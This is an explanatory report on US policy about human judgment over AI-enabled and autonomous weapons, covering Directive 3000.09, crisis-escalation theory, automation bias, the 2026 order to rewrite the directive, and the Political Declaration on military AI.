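# US government policy on human judgment in AI-enabled military decisions and escalation

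## Background: human judgment, decision speed and escalation

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) wants to field such weapons quickly, in large part to deter China from attacking Taiwan.

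Suppose a crisis over Taiwan has run for a week, and a US destroyer is on patrol east of the island. Software that combines radar, satellite and drone data marks thirty fast contacts as an incoming attack and recommends a strike on the Chinese ships it has identified as the launchers. The captain has about four minutes to decide. The contacts may be missiles, decoys, or part of an exercise that has come too close. The captain can shoot at whatever comes within range, strike the ships, or hold fire, and the Chinese commanders watching the destroyer have to guess which the captain will choose. The case raises two questions. The first is whether US policy keeps a person's judgment in that decision, and the second is whether keeping it there makes war less likely. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second, because a captain with four minutes and a warning of an incoming attack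 may exercise judgment and still start a war.

Those four minutes are a matter of decision speed, which is how quickly a force moves from detecting something to acting on it. Decision speed is separate from how quickly the Pentagon buys and fields weapons. A navy can spend ten years buying a missile defense system that fires within seconds.

### Classes of weapon and the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Pentagon classifies weapons with autonomous functions mainly by what the operator does, and much less by how sophisticated the software is. The definitions are in the glossary of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, annotated the January 2023 text line by line in *NOTEWORTHY*.

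A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that its designers intend to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The software may still find and track candidate targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile in its last seconds. A "fire and forget" homing missile counts as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will meet only the targets the crew chose. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning the operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

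Public debate usually describes human control of weapons in terms of a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, a human on the loop watches and can halt it, and with a human out of the loop the weapon proceeds alone. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, in that order. The match is rough, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, so that one decision covers a dozen engagements. Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop. The phrase never appears in the policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision. The revision did not add it.

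A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. Hard cases remain, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes one. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt single tanks across the area, it is unclear whether they are still engaging the group the operator selected.

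The same hardware can also fall into different classes depending on how it is operated. Anduril, a US defense company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself, and has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which Just Security takes to mean that users operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The Aegis combat system on US Navy ships also has modes with different levels of autonomy, so the human's role on the hypothetical destroyer may depend on a setting that the crew can change.

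The software that flagged the thirty contacts falls outside all these classes if it only informs the captain. It is then a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not fire. The directive covers such functions when they are part of a weapon, but exempts systems that are not weapons. This boundary is awkward because the recommendation may influence the captain's choice more than anything in the missile does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system.

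### Judgment and control

US policy requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. This standard calls for broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why a force will use the weapon, not that a person control each shot. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the word "a flexible term" and explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

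Suppose the captain switches the ship's missile defense to automatic for one hour, against missiles only, in a sector with no civilian traffic. The system fires twenty interceptors without anyone approving the individual shots. This would violate a rule requiring human control over each shot, but the captain's decision to switch the system on with those limits may satisfy the judgment standard.

The looser rule makes sense because a mass missile attack leaves no time for twenty approvals. An operator can also approve every shot without exercising judgment, for example by pressing "accept" every four seconds. But under the looser rule, the captain's judgment depends on a forecast of the next hour, and forecasts get worse over longer periods and larger areas. An undefined standard is also hard to fail. According to Just Security, US diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness as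 deliberate in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the environment. That is a fair reason not to write down one fixed level, but it provides no way to recognize a level that is too low.

### Crisis stability and the kinds of escalation

Even when a person makes the decision, the situation can give that person a reason to strike first. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains enough by striking first to be tempted to do so. The idea developed in Cold War nuclear strategy. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), and the chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave.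 But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot and will fire first in self-defense.

Schelling found that such fears do not feed on each other when the players are calm and well-informed. He gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality or by mistake. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side then prefers to hold back as long as the other's probability of a mistaken attack stays below 1 − *h*. Below that limit, fear of the other side's fear does not make either side more likely to attack. If *h* is 0.5, the limit is also 0.5, so both sides hold back when each has a 0.2 probability of a mistaken attack, and both attack when each has a probability of 0.8.

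A spiral does appear once Schelling adds an imperfect warning system. Such a system can dismiss an attacking plane as a seagull or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but at a given level of spending, reducing one increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will act on less evidence, which makes it likelier to attack on a false alarm. Its opponent sees the added danger and becomes willing to act on less evidence too. Each side's chance of attacking now tends to rise with the other's, and depending on the numbers, these increases either level off or keep growing.

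The destroyer's software is a warning system in this sense. Someone has to set how much evidence it needs before it classifies a contact as a threat. Good software could reduce both false alarms and missed threats. Faster decisions would reduce that gain if they left no time for a second look that would distinguish the seagulls from the planes.

A crisis can escalate without a first strike. The RAND Corporation's 2008 monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may see different thresholds. In 1995, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defense target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

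Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a threshold, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when the act is deliberate but those responsible do not foresee its effect on the other side. The monograph's leading example is the advance of United Nations forces into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as when a weapon malfunctions or a crew misidentifies an aircraft. An autonomous weapon could cause accidental escalation through an unintended engagement. As the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012, the directive defines such an engagement as the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

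The kinds of escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot deter a government from crossing a line it does not know about. That government first needs to learn where the line is. Accidents call for testing and for people who can stop a weapon, so a rule about human judgment bears most directly on accidents. A captain may notice that a fishing fleet has been misidentified, but does not know, just by being human, what Beijing would regard as the start of a war. The kinds also overlap. A strike on the Chinese ships because the software mistook decoys for missiles would be deliberate but based on a false premise, and Schelling calls that sort of attack "inadvertent".

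Some scholars think this worry is overdone. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, since few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. This is a strong reply to the worry that a drone could start a war by itself. It has less force against Schelling's problem, in which leaders authorize the attack because they are afraid. In Korea, moreover, a government misjudged a threshold in a war already under way.

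### An illustrative threshold

A simple calculation shows how weapons can change the temptation to strike first. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a side loses nothing if both sides wait, 4 if it strikes first, and 10 if it is struck first. If it puts the chance of being struck at *p*, it loses 10*p* on average by waiting and 4 for certain by striking, so it does better to strike when *p* is above 0.4. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out the same quantity for the Soviet decision to launch a nuclear attack and named it the "critical risk".

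If faster weapons raise the loss from being struck first to 20, because more of the force is destroyed before it can respond, the threshold falls to 0.2. If a side instead relies on many cheap, dispersed systems, no single blow destroys much, so the loss drops to 5 and the threshold rises to 0.8. Suppose the alert on the destroyer leads Washington to put the chance of a Chinese first strike at 0.3. With the same software and the same people, the arithmetic favors attacking if the threshold is 0.2 and waiting if it is 0.4 or 0.8.

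Autonomy can therefore raise or lower the risk of escalation, and Ellsberg's analysis adds a complication. He considered a proposal to place vulnerable, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. They would do little to deter a Soviet first strike, which could easily destroy them, but they would make an American first strike more effective. This would lower the critical risk on both sides, meaning that each would strike first at a lower perceived chance of being attacked. He preferred measures such as missile submarines, which can survive an attack but add little to the ability to strike first.

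The same test applies to attritable drones, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them in combat. The Pentagon sought such drones under its Replicator initiative. If a swarm that can survive a first strike is also good at carrying one out, its owner's loss from striking first might fall from 4 to 2, which would return the owner's threshold to 0.4. The opponent would lose more if struck, so its threshold would be 0.2.

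| Illustrative case | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Faster weapons | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Dispersed, cheap forces | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| The same forces, also good at surprise attack | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| The opponent facing those forces | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |

Ellsberg had all-out nuclear war in mind and described his scheme as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". A captain near Taiwan has choices that the scheme would all count as waiting, such as shooting down only what approaches the ship.

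### The layers of policy

US rules on these matters differ in authority. Statutes rank highest, but the provisions on autonomous weapons that the Congressional Research Service lists, up to the defense act for fiscal year 2026, require notices and reports to Congress and leave the standard of judgment to the Pentagon. Presidential memoranda rank next. They instruct the departments, and a later president can cancel them. President Trump replaced the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) records.

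A department directive binds the whole Pentagon, but the department's own leaders can rewrite it. Doctrine, training and tactics rank below the directive and must translate a word like "appropriate" into specific settings on specific ships. A political declaration has the least legal force because the states that endorse it state how they intend to behave without taking on a binding duty.

The main documents and announcements, by date:

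- 21 November 2012: the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the original directive
- 21 February 2020: the Secretary of Defense's memorandum on AI Ethical Principles
- 25 January 2023: the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued directive
- August 2023: the announcement of Replicator
- 9 November 2023: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy
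- December 2023: the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024, section 251
- October 2024: National Security Memorandum 25
- December 2024: the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, section 1066
- December 2025: the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, section 1061
- 5 June 2026: National Security Presidential Memorandum 11
- 30 September 2026: the announcement of an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported

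## Directive 3000.09: what the human judgment rule requires

The latest public version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. A separate paragraph requires the people who use the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may shoot. The directive never defines "appropriate", so its practical requirements are the tests, interfaces and approvals it mandates.

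### Testing and approval

Testers must verify the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. For example, a drone sent to search one stretch of sea for an hour should stop searching when the hour is up. If a weapon cannot stay within such limits, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator.

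The directive requires the operator's display to be understandable to someone with training, show the system's status, and distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's. It also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not guarantee that the operator can call off every attack, because only operator-supervised weapons must let a person step in, and the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

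The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which allows for some error. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, though it requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Some autonomous weapons also need senior review. Three officials must approve them before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

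In the first review, the officials must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment, keeps to the intended time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets, and limits failures and tampering. They also need to see test plans, plans for following the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated that the actual interfaces, doctrine and training let people exercise judgment, and that programmers can correct unwanted behavior quickly. They must also have a monitoring system in place and a completed full legal review.

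### Exemptions, exclusions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or mass attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
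- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is looser than the one for crewed ships because it does not require a sudden or mass attack. A supervised weapon guarding an uncrewed patrol boat could engage a single approaching Chinese drone and still be exempt. Exempt weapons must still meet the design rule and go through testing, and commanders need specific approval to use them outside their exemption.

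The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, or systems that are not weapons.

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirements. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the outside check on whether developers have met the design rule and the testing duties, but the rule and duties still apply. Congress has since added a notification requirement for waivers to federal law, and AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces the provision.

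### One drone in three uses

Suppose the destroyer from the earlier example carries an armed drone that can search, identify and attack. The first question in the directive's flow chart is whether the drone falls under an earlier approval or is only for semi-autonomous use. If not, the next questions cover the other three exemptions in turn. If any exemption applies, the drone goes through ordinary acquisition procedures. Otherwise, it goes to senior review.

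In the first use, an operator sees four enemy vessels sailing together and sends the drone against them. The drone decides which ship to hit and when. This use is semi-autonomous because the directive lists a particular flotilla as an example of a specific target group. In the second use, the operator draws a box on the chart and tells the drone to attack any ship of a given type that it finds there. No person has selected those ships, so the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon. In the third use, the drone intercepts missiles during a salvo against the destroyer while a crew member watches and can stop it. The drone is again acting as an autonomous weapon, but this use fits the exemption for defending crewed platforms.

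| Intended use | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Strike a flotilla that the operator picked | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Search an area for any ship of a given type | Autonomous | Before development and before fielding |
| Defend a crewed ship against a missile salvo, under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | None |

The table lists each use as if it were the drone's only use. If a drone has all three modes, the whole system requires review because of the search mode.

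The distinction between the first two uses depends on the definition of "specific target group". If a type of ship qualified, the operator could name "all destroyers of this type" as the target group, and the search would count as semi-autonomous. But as with the scattered tanks, the definition does not settle every case. The operator might select the four vessels, lose sight of them for forty minutes, and then launch the drone with a description of their type and last position. Although the operator had a discrete group in mind, the drone has only a type and an area to search, nearly the same information it had in the second use.

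### What changed from 2012, and what critics make of it

When the revision came out, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also described the core as unchanged. The policy sentence is almost identical, but some details became stricter and others looser.

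The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), used the term "specific target group" without defining it. It required weapons to keep to an intended timeframe but did not mention geographic area. The 2023 version defined the term and added geographic area to the requirement. It also added a flow chart, a working group that advises on reviews, and explicit checks on risks to non-targets and on AI ethics.

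Other edits gave the Pentagon more discretion. The exemption now covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles, as well as networked defenses, where the weapon is away from the place it protects. It still excludes supervised defensive weapons that target people, as it did in 2012. The old text barred waivers of the legal review, but the new waiver clause does not. This change matters less because another paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews.

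The 2023 revision also dropped a requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to select new targets if they lose their communications link. Under the new text, a drone intended to select new targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and would need senior review. But the exemption from that review no longer states the design requirement, and a drone's owner would be most tempted to let it continue alone when the link is lost.

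Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, considers the directive an inadequate substitute for binding law. The text supports this view in one respect, because it creates a procedure for approving autonomous weapons but prohibits none, a point Horowitz made in 2023. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw the revision as a helpful clarification that imposed no major new limits. Scharre's point about the target-group definition partly answers the critics, because a clearer definition makes it harder to pass off an area search as semi-autonomous.

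In NOTUS's 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz also said he was not very worried about a further update, because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that hit their own side. But reliability does not address the objection that a machine should not choose whom to kill, and a weapon that works perfectly can still attack something the Chinese government considers off limits. Horowitz also thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

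### Escalation and decision support

The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements. It contains no requirement about escalation or behavior in a crisis. Reviewers must consider whether a weapon will hit the wrong target and whether enemy countermeasures might defeat it, but not how an opposing commander would interpret its actions. They also review each system separately. If the Navy fields an approved search drone, an exempt interceptor and a new warning system on the same ship, the directive does not require anyone to assess how the combination affects the four minutes the captain has to decide.

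Rules of engagement could fill part of this gap. A fleet commander might forbid autonomous search within some distance of Chinese warships, and the directive would require crews to obey. But approval of the weapon does not guarantee that a commander will issue such an order.

The directive also does not cover decision-support software unless it is part of a weapon. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 shows why this matters. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) put the number of children killed at about 120. It also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for identifying targets, supplied by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds or less, but many people worked in parallel, so the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on each target.

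According to NOTUS, the school was labeled a military facility because of reportedly outdated data. Press accounts citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir denies there is evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is still unclear whether software proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, and whether a slower check would have caught the error. If the database label was simply wrong, people working without AI could have made the same mistake. But AI may have changed how many such labels a headquarters could act on in a day.

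### When a person approves but does not judge

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The problem is older than current AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

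In the Tornado case, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognizing generic threats instead of identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The crew could have held fire, but they had little time or basis for rejecting the system's classification.

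Supervised systems that defend troops against missiles are normally exempt from senior review. The exemption is defensible because such systems have a long record and hesitation can kill the people they protect. But it also means there is no extra scrutiny for the kind of engagement in which a supervisor has the least time to think.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested it in a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could revise their answers after getting advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the effect leveled off among those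 who knew most.

The participants were members of the public facing no real danger, so the results do not give an error rate for trained crews. But they are relevant to the directive's requirement to certify that operators have been trained. A short course could move a sailor from distrust to over-reliance, and a certificate of training would not show whether this had happened. A better test would give crews plausible but wrong recommendations under time pressure and count how many they reject.

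### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum on AI. It gives the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and calls for yearly reviews after that. No updated version appears to be public as of early December 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued a new text without publishing it.

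The memorandum gives some indication of what an update should contain. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgment. The memorandum allows the Pentagon to keep the existing standard but does not require it to.

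Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the update a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including when it results from decision-support systems' recommendations, and whether adversaries might provoke accidents to make the United States lose its bases in allied countries. He also asked about manipulation by adversaries, harm to civilians in host nations, briefings for allies, and staff to deal with civilian harm, including at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. He requested answers by 26 June. He did not ask how an adversary might react to an autonomous weapon in a crisis.

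A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and said the directive's position is that an operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This does not match the directive's text. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the judgment requirement does not mean a human in the loop, and that the directive provides a way to approve weapons that work without one. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which would fit the directive, but most listeners would take the phrase as a promise that someone approves each attack.

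The same question was behind a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of the company's models, including in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

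Congress may write part of the directive into law. The Senate draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the standard to some decision-support software, which the directive does not cover. The draft would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require reports to Congress on incidents. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But the draft does not spell out what human judgment would involve, so making the standard law would not clarify it.

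The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed draft on the day Trump signed NSPM-11. The draft would require the Pentagon to update the directive and take account of many of the same issues. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the new rules' path through the full Congress as uncertain, and the final act may differ from both committee drafts.

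The Pentagon will need staff to carry out the next version of the directive, whatever it requires. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer advises on AI in weapons and issues guidance on testing it. In October 2026 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined that office's work on responsible AI. As of February, the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts for this work, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The directive makes consistency with this plan a condition of senior review for weapons that use AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also records that the office stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary in August 2025 and now reports to the Under Secretary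 for Research and Engineering, one of the officials who approve weapons for development.

The office that oversees operational testing has shrunk as well. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop functions that the law does not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing another GAO review, reports that the office had 173 weapons on its oversight list that month and later removed 90. Some of those programs had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO (2026) that the services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid certain tests. The directive requires realistic testing whichever route a weapon takes and whether or not it is on the list. But if a weapon is off the list and exempt from senior review, the service that wants it largely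 judges its own tests.

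## The Political Declaration and US commitments on human control

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. To encourage similar practices in other militaries, the United States launched a voluntary code, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023, and had revised it by that November. The revised text has ten measures, lettered A to J. Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on each measure in a paper named after the Declaration. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the text, while Chris Jenks, an Army legal adviser, did not. They stress that the Declaration creates no new obligations under international law.

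### The ten measures

The Declaration covers all "military AI capabilities". According to Steene and Jenks, these include decision-support systems, intelligence tools, and even payroll and promotion software. The Declaration therefore covers the warning software on the hypothetical destroyer, even if the directive does not.

Measure A calls on armed forces to adopt the principles. Under measure B, states should take steps "such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI lawful, and should consider how AI could better protect civilians. Measure B is more flexible than the directive, which requires a legal review of the weapons it covers. Steene and Jenks count training and procedures for reporting violations among the other suitable steps.

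Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks give the directive's senior review as an example. The measure the United States endorsed is broader than that review, which covers only certain autonomous weapons. Software that recommends strikes could qualify as high-consequence without being a weapon. The measure is also vaguer, since it does not specify which officials are responsible, set stages of approval or define "high-consequence".

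Under measures E and G, the people who use the systems should take appropriate care, as the directive also requires, and have enough training to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias. But these are judgments about using a system, while the directive's standard is about judgment over the use of force. The captain might understand the warning software well, know its error rate, and still have only four minutes to decide on a strike. Training would help, but measure G does not require that the captain have enough time to apply it.

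Four measures cover design and testing. States should minimize unintended bias (D), keep development methods open to audit (F), give each system well-defined uses (H), and test it rigorously throughout its life (I). D comes from the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles. H and I resemble the directive's testing rules but omit the requirement to test against an adaptive adversary. Steene and Jenks explain that under F a state's own defense personnel conduct the audits, so neither rivals nor allies gain a right to inspect.

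Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The safeguard need not involve a person, so measure J does not guarantee a human veto over an attack. One of Steene and Jenks's examples is an automatic self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle, which reacts faster than a human controller could.

### What changed between February and November 2023

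The February version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) had twelve practices. The November text made the practice on continued discussions a general commitment and omitted the one on nuclear weapons.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel should exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel should exercise appropriate care; judgment appears only in the training measure |
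| Nuclear weapons | States should keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No provision |
| Disengagement | States should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems | This ability is an example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | Discussions should cover how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | No mention |
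| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |
| Law | Use in armed conflict must comply with humanitarian law | All military use must comply with applicable international law |

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the February practices, including the disengagement and export provisions. Some reporters put the nuclear provision in the headline, as in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

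No official explanation for the two main deletions appears to be public, and Steene and Jenks do not give one. The nuclear provision may have seemed out of place in a code meant for many militaries, since most endorsing states have no nuclear weapons, but this is a guess and does not explain why the phrase on human judgment was dropped. Both versions require a "responsible human chain of command and control", which makes people accountable but does not specify what they must decide.

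Steene and Jenks read measure G as saying that operators and commanders "must make" context-informed judgments. That reading would restore part of what was deleted, but the measure only calls for training that enables such judgments. The deletion does not affect the Pentagon, which still has the directive, but it means the United States cannot cite the Declaration when asking an ally to adopt the same standard.

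### The endorsers and China's position

Steene and Jenks report that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports 47 later that month. The number had reached 54 by March 2024, and the State Department's list of late November 2024 has 58. The endorsers include Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain, some of the allies most likely to matter in a war over Taiwan.

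China has not endorsed the Declaration. Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023, called its absence notable. Summaries that list China as an endorser probably confuse the Declaration with the "call to action" from the same event, the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), representatives of 57 governments agreed on the call to action, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which was not invited.

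The endorsers held their first plenary meeting in March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes plans for three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A later side event at the United Nations promoted expert exchanges and help for states with less experience. The Declaration led to continuing contact, but these activities do not show whether any military changed how it tests or uses AI.

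### US support since 2025

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the US endorsement or publicly reaffirmed it, but its conduct elsewhere suggests little enthusiasm for such agreements. The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a non-binding document that affirmed human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it at the summit. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, but not the United States or China. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, this was the first REAIM outcome document that neither country supported.

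Several attendees told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign, according to Dawn. That may be why the number of signatories was low, but it does not explain the US decision not to sign.

The UN votes are clearer evidence of a change. In 2024 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In November 2025 it voted against a similar one in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US objection that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting to exchange views. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5, with the United States again opposed,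 according to the United Nations.

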